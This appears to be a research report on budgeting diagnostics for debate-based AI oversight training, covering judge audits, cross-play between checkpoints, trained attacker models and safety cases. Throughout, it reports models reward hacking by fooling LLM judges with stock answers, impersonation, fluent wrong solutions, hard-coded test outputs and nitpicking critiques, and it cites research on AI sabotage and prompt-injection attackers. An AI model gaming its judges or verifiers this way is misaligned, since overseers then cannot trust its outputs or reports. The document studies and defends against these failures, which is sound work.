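The judges that were easiest to fool accepted about 20% of responses on hard problems and 64% on easy ones, so an accepted exploit had an advantage of about 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. Exposure counts rewards without adjusting for this difference. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

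Easy problems don't always give this protection. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model earned a hidden bonus for using a particular word. The word appeared in half the responses after 38 steps when the visible task was nearly impossible, 47 when it was trivial, and 58 to 77 when the model could gradually improve. The bonus was added to the task reward, so responses with the word still earned more when every response completed the task. By contrast, in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, an exploit and a correct answer earned the same reward.

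### Patterns too rare to measure

The unseeded model wrote any of the 14 patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses. At that rate, a 4,000-sample audit would have about a 65% chance of finding none. Even if a judge accepted all 14 patterns, their combined exposure would be below 0.03. The lowest exposure that led to exploitation in the main runs was 1.92, and no exploitation occurred in the three unseeded controls.

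If a pattern never appears in 4,000 samples, its exposure is at most 0.19, with 95% confidence. The safe threshold depends on the training setup, though 0.19 looks safe for a run like these. One word that Prime Intellect rewarded appeared in 0.16% of stories before training. With 128 stories per step, that is an exposure of about 0.2, yet after 100 steps the word was in 48% of stories. The learning rate was 100 times higher than in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, which probably accounts for much of the difference. The starting rate is also uncertain. All the reported rates are multiples of 1/640, so the word may have appeared only once in the baseline sample.

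The research group EleutherAI tried to measure rarer exploits by importance sampling. They started the model's reasoning with text that made an exploit more likely, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text on its own. Early in training, the estimates were too low by a factor of hundreds to 100,000. Most early exploits came from reasoning that never mentioned exploiting anything, so the method missed the kind of reasoning that usually led to them.

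The trend in the estimates correctly predicted which types of exploit would become common, but this mostly meant distinguishing a model fine-tuned on exploits from models without that fine-tuning. EleutherAI did not test the method on reinforcement learning.

### Errors that nobody has listed

A list of stock responses also leaves out ordinary mistakes. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models against judges that had no reference answers. The models learned to write fluent solutions with a wrong setup or an arithmetic error. A judge accepted one solution that was correct until the last step, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

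If a developer treats all wrong answers as one broad pattern, the judge's error rate for that pattern can change during training. One of Wang's judges accepted 27% of a model's wrong answers at the start and 86% after 100 steps, as the model shifted towards the kinds of mistake that the judge missed. Wang also tested whether measurements taken before training could predict how badly new judges would be fooled, but the test included only three new judges and was inconclusive.

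In other settings, errors that a starting audit finds may not grow. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models to write code that had to pass a weak set of tests. Sixteen samples per task, taken before training, predicted well which tasks would reward wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80). But the share of rewarded programs that failed a stronger set of tests rose only from 14.5% to 15.2% over 400 steps. Passing programs earned the same reward whether they were right or wrong, so little pushed training towards the wrong ones.

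The most common accepted error also does not always come to dominate training. In one of the coding environments that Deng and colleagues studied, a program could earn full reward by passing only the visible example tests. Most of the programs that did so were honest but incorrect attempts, and few hard-coded the expected outputs. Hard-coding still came to dominate training. Their analysis suggests that reinforcing hard-coding on one problem made it more likely on others, an effect that exposure does not capture.

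Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition for accepted errors to spread. They assume very small updates and a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response. Let $q$ now be the share of accepted responses that are wrong, and let $s_H$, $s_G$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probability of accepted errors, correct responses and rejected responses. Then $q$ rises exactly when

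$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The first term is positive when updates that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour errors over correct responses. The second term grows as errors become more common, if the gradients stay the same. Since every term depends on the current policy, an audit at the start can't show whether errors will keep spreading.

Moya and colleagues also prove that a developer cannot tell from the training record alone which accepted responses are wrong. Lyu and colleagues avoided this problem because their stock responses are wrong by design. A developer needs true labels to audit ordinary mistakes.

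### After the first exploit

Exposure predicts the first exploit but not the one that replaces it. In six of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, a second exploit became common later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. In one of these runs, the first exploit began at step 40 and the second at step 170.

GRPO explains this too. Once pattern A fills most of a group, the average acceptance rate approaches 61%, and A no longer scores above average. Pattern B, which the judge accepts 90% of the time, can still gain if the policy keeps producing it. In the run from the table, the policy had stopped producing B, so A stayed dominant. Repeating the audit at later checkpoints would show which patterns the policy still produces, though Lyu and colleagues did not test whether this predicts takeovers.

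### When a critic adapts too

Lyu and colleagues trained one player against a frozen judge, so each pattern's acceptance rate was essentially fixed. In a debate, the acceptance rate also depends on the critic. Suppose 2% of a proposer's solutions follow one pattern and the judge accepts 60% of them, while 1% follow another and the judge accepts 50%. With 256 solutions per step, the exposures are 3.1 and 1.3. If the critic learns to point out the error in the first pattern and its acceptance rate falls to 10%, its exposure drops to 0.5, below that of the second. If the critic later forgets how to do this, the first pattern can again have the higher exposure.

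The developer therefore has to measure acceptance with the current critic present. For the 30-billion-parameter players, 6,594 critiques and verdicts would cost about $10 per critic. Figures from a judge working alone are a poor substitute, because Elasky and colleagues found that some judges did less of their own checking when a critic was present. An audit without a critic could also predict the wrong exploit, because the proposer that Kenton and colleagues trained against a critic did not develop the impersonation that became so common without one.

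The critic needs its own audit because it gains when the judge rejects a correct solution. The critic that Kenton and colleagues studied often conceded early in training, but it later learned to nitpick ambiguities in the problem instead, such as whether numbers had to be real or could be complex. Nitpicking rarely won a majority of the eight votes, but it sometimes won a few, and each vote earned reward. An audit that counted only majority verdicts would have given nitpicking an exposure near zero.

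### Where an attacker begins and how much it could gain

An exposure audit forecasts where an attacker will begin, but it does not estimate exploitability, which depends on the best available strategy even if the player rarely uses it now. In the run with patterns A and B, the judge accepted about 21% of the starting model's responses. Always writing A, the pattern with higher exposure, would raise that to about 61%, while always writing B would raise it to about 90%. The unseeded model almost never writes either pattern, yet it could gain about as much by switching to B.

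Always writing the pattern that the judge accepts most often is an attack that needs no training, so the judge's acceptance rates alone give a lower bound on exploitability. A trained attacker is still needed to look for patterns that nobody has listed.

The forecast can also help test that attacker. If a pattern has high exposure on hard problems and the attacker still has not found it long after the predicted step, something is probably wrong with the attacker's training, and its failure to gain is poor evidence that the players have converged.

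## Dividing a budget among diagnostics

During a debate training run, a developer has to decide when to stop training, whether to change the game, and whether to rely on the finished players. A diagnostic is worth running only if some possible result would change one of these decisions. For example, if the compute has run out and training will end tomorrow regardless, there is little point in checking whether the newest critic still beats last week's proposer.

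The decisions require very different amounts of evidence. One opponent with a confirmed gain is enough to show that a player has not converged, whether the developer found that opponent by training, prompting or accident. No search can show that such an opponent doesn't exist, and even a reasonable attempt takes a lot of compute.

| Current plan | Weakest evidence that would change it | Cost of looking |
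|---|---|---|
| Keep training | Newer players no longer beat slightly older opponents | $10 to $39 |
| Stop training | One opponent makes a confirmed gain against a final player | $1 to $37 |
| Keep the game as it is | A judge error has high exposure, or an attack wins by misleading the judge | $8, plus reading transcripts |
| Treat the result as unproven | Trained attackers in both roles fail, after the same method has found a planted weakness | $800 or more |

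These prices are for the debate between 30-billion-parameter players, where a 100-step training run costs $274. They exclude the judge's cost, except in the exposure audit, which consists mostly of verdicts.

### What a safety case would require

The amount of evidence needed for the last decision depends on what the developer wants to claim. Buhl and colleagues describe a demanding case, in which an AI system does research inside an AI company on questions that would take people 5 to 15 days. The developer has to argue that the system will not sabotage the research. The first of the four main claims in that argument is that debate training has reached an approximate global equilibrium.

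They divide this claim into three parts. First, the developer needs a proof that players with realistic computing power can be at such an equilibrium, which no diagnostic can supply. Second, the developer needs evidence that training has settled at a local equilibrium, for which they suggest diminishing returns and outputs that look roughly reasonable. Cross-play can provide much of this evidence for less than $80. Third, the developer needs to show that the local equilibrium is also global, which is the expensive part. For this they want an "exploration guarantee", or evidence that the players are not missing out on high reward from strategies they haven't tried.

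Their early ideas for providing one include best-of-N sampling from a trusted model and training a separate model to predict the returns to exploration. They also suggest freezing Alice, the prover in their protocol, and training her opponent Bob further. If Alice's reward doesn't fall much, they would count this as evidence that she was not avoiding good strategies during training. But the test seems to be evidence only that Alice's current strategy is hard to beat. She might still have a better one against Bob, and checking that requires freezing Bob and training Alice.

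Two features of the safety case would raise the cost. The players keep training during deployment, so evidence about convergence goes out of date. A "checker" version of the model also reviews each finished research paper, and its training needs separate evidence of convergence and exploration. Replaying six saved attackers for 400 games each against updated players would cost only about $6, but old attackers can miss weaknesses that a retrained attacker would find.

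*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for justifying a system after development, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life. This is a good reason to spread the tests over a training run. Otherwise, the developer may pay for the run and several attackers before discovering a judge error that would have cost $8 to find beforehand.

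### A staged plan

The following plan is a proposal, and no developer appears to have tried it in full.

Before training, the developer audits the judge and the starting players for exposure, and the result can change the choice of judge. Lyu and colleagues audited two recent Qwen models as possible judges. One accepted a lone curly bracket as a correct answer on 85% of problems. The other accepted each of the 14 flawed patterns on at most 1.5% of problems. The researchers left the second model out of their training runs because it was too hard to fool for an experiment on exploitation, but a developer should prefer it for that reason. All their audits together took about 12 of the project's 242 GPU-hours.

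During training, each saved player plays the opponents saved just before and just after it. The training logs already contain the self-play results, so only the 38 cells beside the diagonal need new games. Training continues as long as newer players keep beating older opponents. When they stop winning, the developer plays the latest pair against all the saved opponents to look for slow cycles and forgotten skills.

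Cross-play raises doubt about convergence if, for example, an old critic beats the latest proposer or newer players keep winning after the reward curve has flattened. The developer then tries stand-in attackers made by prompting and best-of-10 sampling. These take so little compute that they are worth running on any checkpoint someone intends to use, even if cross-play has raised no doubt.

Before anyone relies on the players, the developer trains attackers against both, even if the cross-play results are good. If an attack succeeds, someone has to read the transcripts to decide what to do next. More training may help if a new critic wins by finding real mistakes. If it wins by misleading the judge, more training could make the problem worse, and the game needs to change.

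### The plan at 10%, 50% and 500% of training cost

| Spending | 10% budget | 50% budget | 500% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure audit | $8 | $8 | $8 |
| Neighbouring checkpoints | $10 | $39 | $39 |
| Final pair against saved opponents | $9 | $37 | $37 |
| Prompting and best-of-10, both roles | – | $45 | $45 |
| Six trained attackers | – | – | $1,218 |
| Replays and final measurements | – | $8 | $23 |
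| Total | $27 | $137 | $1,370 |

With 10% of the training compute, the developer can play 100 games in each cross-play cell. Pooling the later cells could detect an average advantage of about three percentage points for newer players over their neighbours. Single cells are much less precise. After allowing for the number of comparisons, an old opponent would have to do about 20 points better than the current one to stand out reliably. The developer can claim that the players have roughly stopped improving against recent opponents and have not become much worse at beating old ones. That is enough to decide when to stop an experimental run, but it is not evidence about opponents outside the run.

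The 50% budget covers 400 games per cell, which halves these margins, and some simple attacks on the final players. A ten-point gain by a newly prompted critic would probably be detectable. If no such gain appears, the developer can add that a few attackers made without training also failed, though this is still far from showing convergence.

A developer who suspects that the players have not converged might instead spend about $132 of the $137 on the 10% package and a critic trained for 50 steps. If the critic gains, the developer knows to continue training or change the game. If it doesn't, the result is only weak evidence of convergence, because 50 steps on one side is a short search.

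With a budget of 500%, the developer can train three attackers in each role for 100 steps. If none of them gains, about 1,240 measurement games per attacker can support the claim that each one's true gain is below five points. Each test has an 80% chance of reaching this conclusion when the true gain is zero, so one or two of the six will probably need more games. The developer can then say that six attackers of a stated size and training length could not gain five points in this game, on these questions and with this judge.

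That would be much better evidence than any published debate experiment has provided, but it wouldn't show that exploitability is below ten points, because a longer or different attack might still succeed. It also wouldn't show that the proposer's answers are true.

The $1,218 for six similar attackers may be better spent if one attacker in each role is replaced with a control, in which the same method attacks a player with a planted weakness. The total cost is about the same. In the Generals.io experiments, two of five training runs were stuck for most of the day. If attackers fail independently at that rate, using two per role instead of three raises the chance that all of them fail from 6% to 16%. But a third attacker doesn't help if the method can't find the weakness, and only the control tests for this. The control should run first, so that if it fails, only about $200 has been spent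 and the rest can go toward a better method.

The developer pays the full price only when the attacks fail. If the first trained critic makes a large gain, the developer can stop testing after spending about $210.

Adding eight judge votes to every game raises the cost of the training run to $432 and the cost of the six attackers to about $2,160, so the attackers alone would use up the whole 500% budget. The shares also depend on run length. For a 1,000-step run, the six attackers would cost 44% as much as training, but each would have trained for a tenth as many steps as the players.

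### What other developers have spent on attackers

No AI developer appears to have published a compute budget for testing convergence in an oversight game. The best-documented use of compute for attackers comes from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a league of 12 agents training at the same time. Three were main agents, one for each of the game's races. Three "main exploiters" trained against the main agents, and six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses across the whole league. Each agent used 32 specialised chips for 44 days, so the nine exploiters used 75% of the compute. DeepMind (2019) said it had added agents whose "sole purpose" was to expose the main agent's weaknesses. Strictly, this describes only the three main exploiters,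 which used 25% of the compute.

Measured on the same scale as the budgets above, AlphaStar's attackers therefore used 300%, or 100% counting only the main exploiters. This compute also improved the players, because the main agents trained against the exploiters. In a simplified experiment, main agents trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about 84% of games against the agents trained without exploiters.

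The exploiters also acted as a running diagnostic. Each main exploiter restarted from its initial weights after it had beaten all three main agents in more than 70% of games or reached a time limit. The main exploiters became less successful over the run, which Vinyals and colleagues interpret as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. Later exploiters might also have needed more time than the limit allowed. Because the main agents had trained against these exploiters, it was important to test them against other opponents. Vinyals and colleagues used held-out agents that followed particular human strategies, and the main agents improved against them too. A developer who adds exploiters to debate training would likewise need new attackers for the final test.

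Even a league made up mostly of exploiters can produce little variety in its attacks. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a smaller league modelled on AlphaStar's, in which four of the five agents were exploiters. In several runs, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within a few days, and the whole league used few types of unit. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters with specific goals were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters. A debate developer could copy this with almost no extra compute by telling one critic to look for algebra errors, another for unstated assumptions and a third for misread questions.

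*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI attacker, a language model that searches for ways to make other models follow malicious instructions hidden in what they read. Training it took roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. That would be about 100% of one run on the scale used here, although OpenAI uses the attacker on many models. *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, from The Next Web, gives a figure that is harder to compare. The 20% is a share of the inference compute that OpenAI monitors, and the company did not say how much of its total compute it monitors.

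A diagnostics budget equal to 500% of debate training spending could still be a small share of a large developer's research and development (R&D) compute budget. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, including $500 million on the final training runs of released models. If debate had accounted for a tenth of the spending on final runs, or $50 million, diagnostics at 500% would have cost $250 million, which is 5% of the R&D compute budget. At 50%, they would have cost $25 million, or 0.5%.

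Under the same assumption, diagnostics would take a larger share of the budget at a company that spends more of its compute on final runs. MiniMax spent about $141 million on R&D compute over a year, roughly 23% of it on final runs. Diagnostics at 50% of final-run spending would take about $16 million, or 11% of the total. Denain and Wu note that their estimate for MiniMax depends heavily on one video model, and that leaving it out would reduce the final-run share to about 12%. In either case, the money would probably come out of the budget for experiments.

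### Why compression saves so little

Researchers have found ways to run standard benchmarks with far fewer questions. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, an article from the EvalEval Coalition, compares how well this works for different kinds of test.

| Kind of test | Reduction that keeps the ranking of models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | 100 to 200 times | HELM, a broad benchmark of language models |
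| Agents doing tasks | 2 to 3.5 times | Keeping only tasks that 30% to 70% of past attempts solved |
| Tests that train a model | About 1 | The Well, which trains each new design 80 times |

A test made of fixed questions can be shortened a lot, because a small subset often shows most of the differences between models. Removing agent tasks saves less and adds more noise, because each attempt is long and varies from one run to the next. A test that involves training can't be shortened this way, because the developer has to measure the trained model, and stopping the training early produces a different model.

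Cross-play resembles the agent tests. At 400 games per cell, compressing it by a factor of 3.5 would cut its cost from $76 to about $22. In the 500% budget, this would save only 4% of the total, because the trained attackers account for almost all of the cost.

Even this saving is doubtful for convergence tests, because preserving the ranking of clearly different models is easier than measuring a small gap between two similar checkpoints. The filter for medium difficulty could also remove the most important questions. A proposer might win 95% of its games on some type of question because no critic has noticed a flaw. The filter would discard those questions, even though a new attacker could gain the most on them.

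The article's advice on ordering and sharing tests is more useful. Flash-HELM, a version of HELM, runs a quick test on every model and then tests only the leading ones thoroughly, much as the staged plan does. Sharing full results lets other researchers avoid repeating a test. For debate, someone could publish frozen players with known weaknesses, along with the attackers that found them. Other developers could then check their attack methods without first training their own players.

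### One strong attacker

A developer could instead spend the entire $1,370 on training a single critic for about 650 steps. This could find exploits that appear only after long training, as some did against GPT-5 nano and in Go.

If only the proposer will be deployed, and the developer cares only about how easily critics can beat it, a long attack by one critic is reasonable. But a claim about equilibrium also requires an attack on the critic, and one seed may get stuck however long it trains. A compromise is to run the control first and then train one attacker per role for 200 steps, which takes the same compute as training two per role for 100 steps. Debate experiments provide too little evidence to say which would find more weaknesses. Results from other games suggest that a developer should include at least one attack much longer than the rest.

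### One attacker for many runs

A developer who trains ten similar pairs of debaters can reuse one attacker across them, so an attacker that costs $1,218 adds only about $120 to each run. OpenAI's experience gives some support for training such an attacker against several opponents. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained against a frozen defender did well mainly against that defender and were more likely to settle on a single kind of attack. An early version of the attacker, trained against nine frozen models, learned different attacks for different opponents.

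An attacker used to test convergence can be narrow, because it only has to beat one particular player. An attacker shared between runs is therefore a good first test, especially for weaknesses that the runs have in common. If it wins, the developer doesn't need to train a new one. If it loses, the developer has to train it further against that player before drawing any conclusion.

Teams could save compute in the same way by cooperating, provided they use the same judge. A critic that has learned how one judge behaves may be of little use against another.

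### Testing a small model and extrapolating

With Kimi K3.1 Pro as the player model, six trained attackers would cost about $91,000, or 75 times as much as with the 30-billion-parameter players. Testing the smaller model thoroughly would cost less, but the larger one may behave differently.

Some properties may carry over, as the timing of known exploits did in the simulator that Deng and colleagues fitted to a small model. Small runs are also useful for debugging the attack method, comparing rules for the game, and finding out how often attackers get stuck.

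A failed attack on small players is weak evidence that an attack on large ones would fail too. The larger proposer may hide mistakes in ways that the smaller one can't, and the larger critic may find arguments that no small attacker would sample. If the judge stays the same size, the players also become larger relative to it, which changes how much a critic helps. A developer could reduce the risk by testing three or four sizes and looking for a trend, but would still need to run at least one attack on the model that people will use. An exploit found in a small model is more useful than a failed attack, because the developer can describe it in a prompt and test it on the large model in only a few hundred games.

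### Cheaper games

The remaining option is to design the game so that every test takes less compute, for example by using shorter critiques, fewer turns or a simpler judge. If the developer also trains on the simpler game, training costs less too, so the diagnostics cost less but remain about the same share of the run. If the developer simplifies only the tests, the results describe a game that the players did not train on.

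Simpler games may also converge because they leave out the arguments that matter. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their word limits, of up to 150 words, prevent a critic from explaining subtle errors in enough depth. Suppose the only winning objection takes 400 words. A game with a limit of 100 could be at equilibrium with a wrong answer that no critic can refute. The attackers would fail because of the word limit, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the proposer was sound. This risk is greater for the research tasks that Buhl and colleagues have in mind than for a competition problem with a one-line answer.

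Saving compute with a simpler judge can also conflict with saving it through shorter debates. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal didn't help their normal judge, but when they weakened the judge, they needed a rebuttal to restore most of the lost accuracy. A developer who chose a simpler judge might therefore have to use some of the saved compute on the extra turn.
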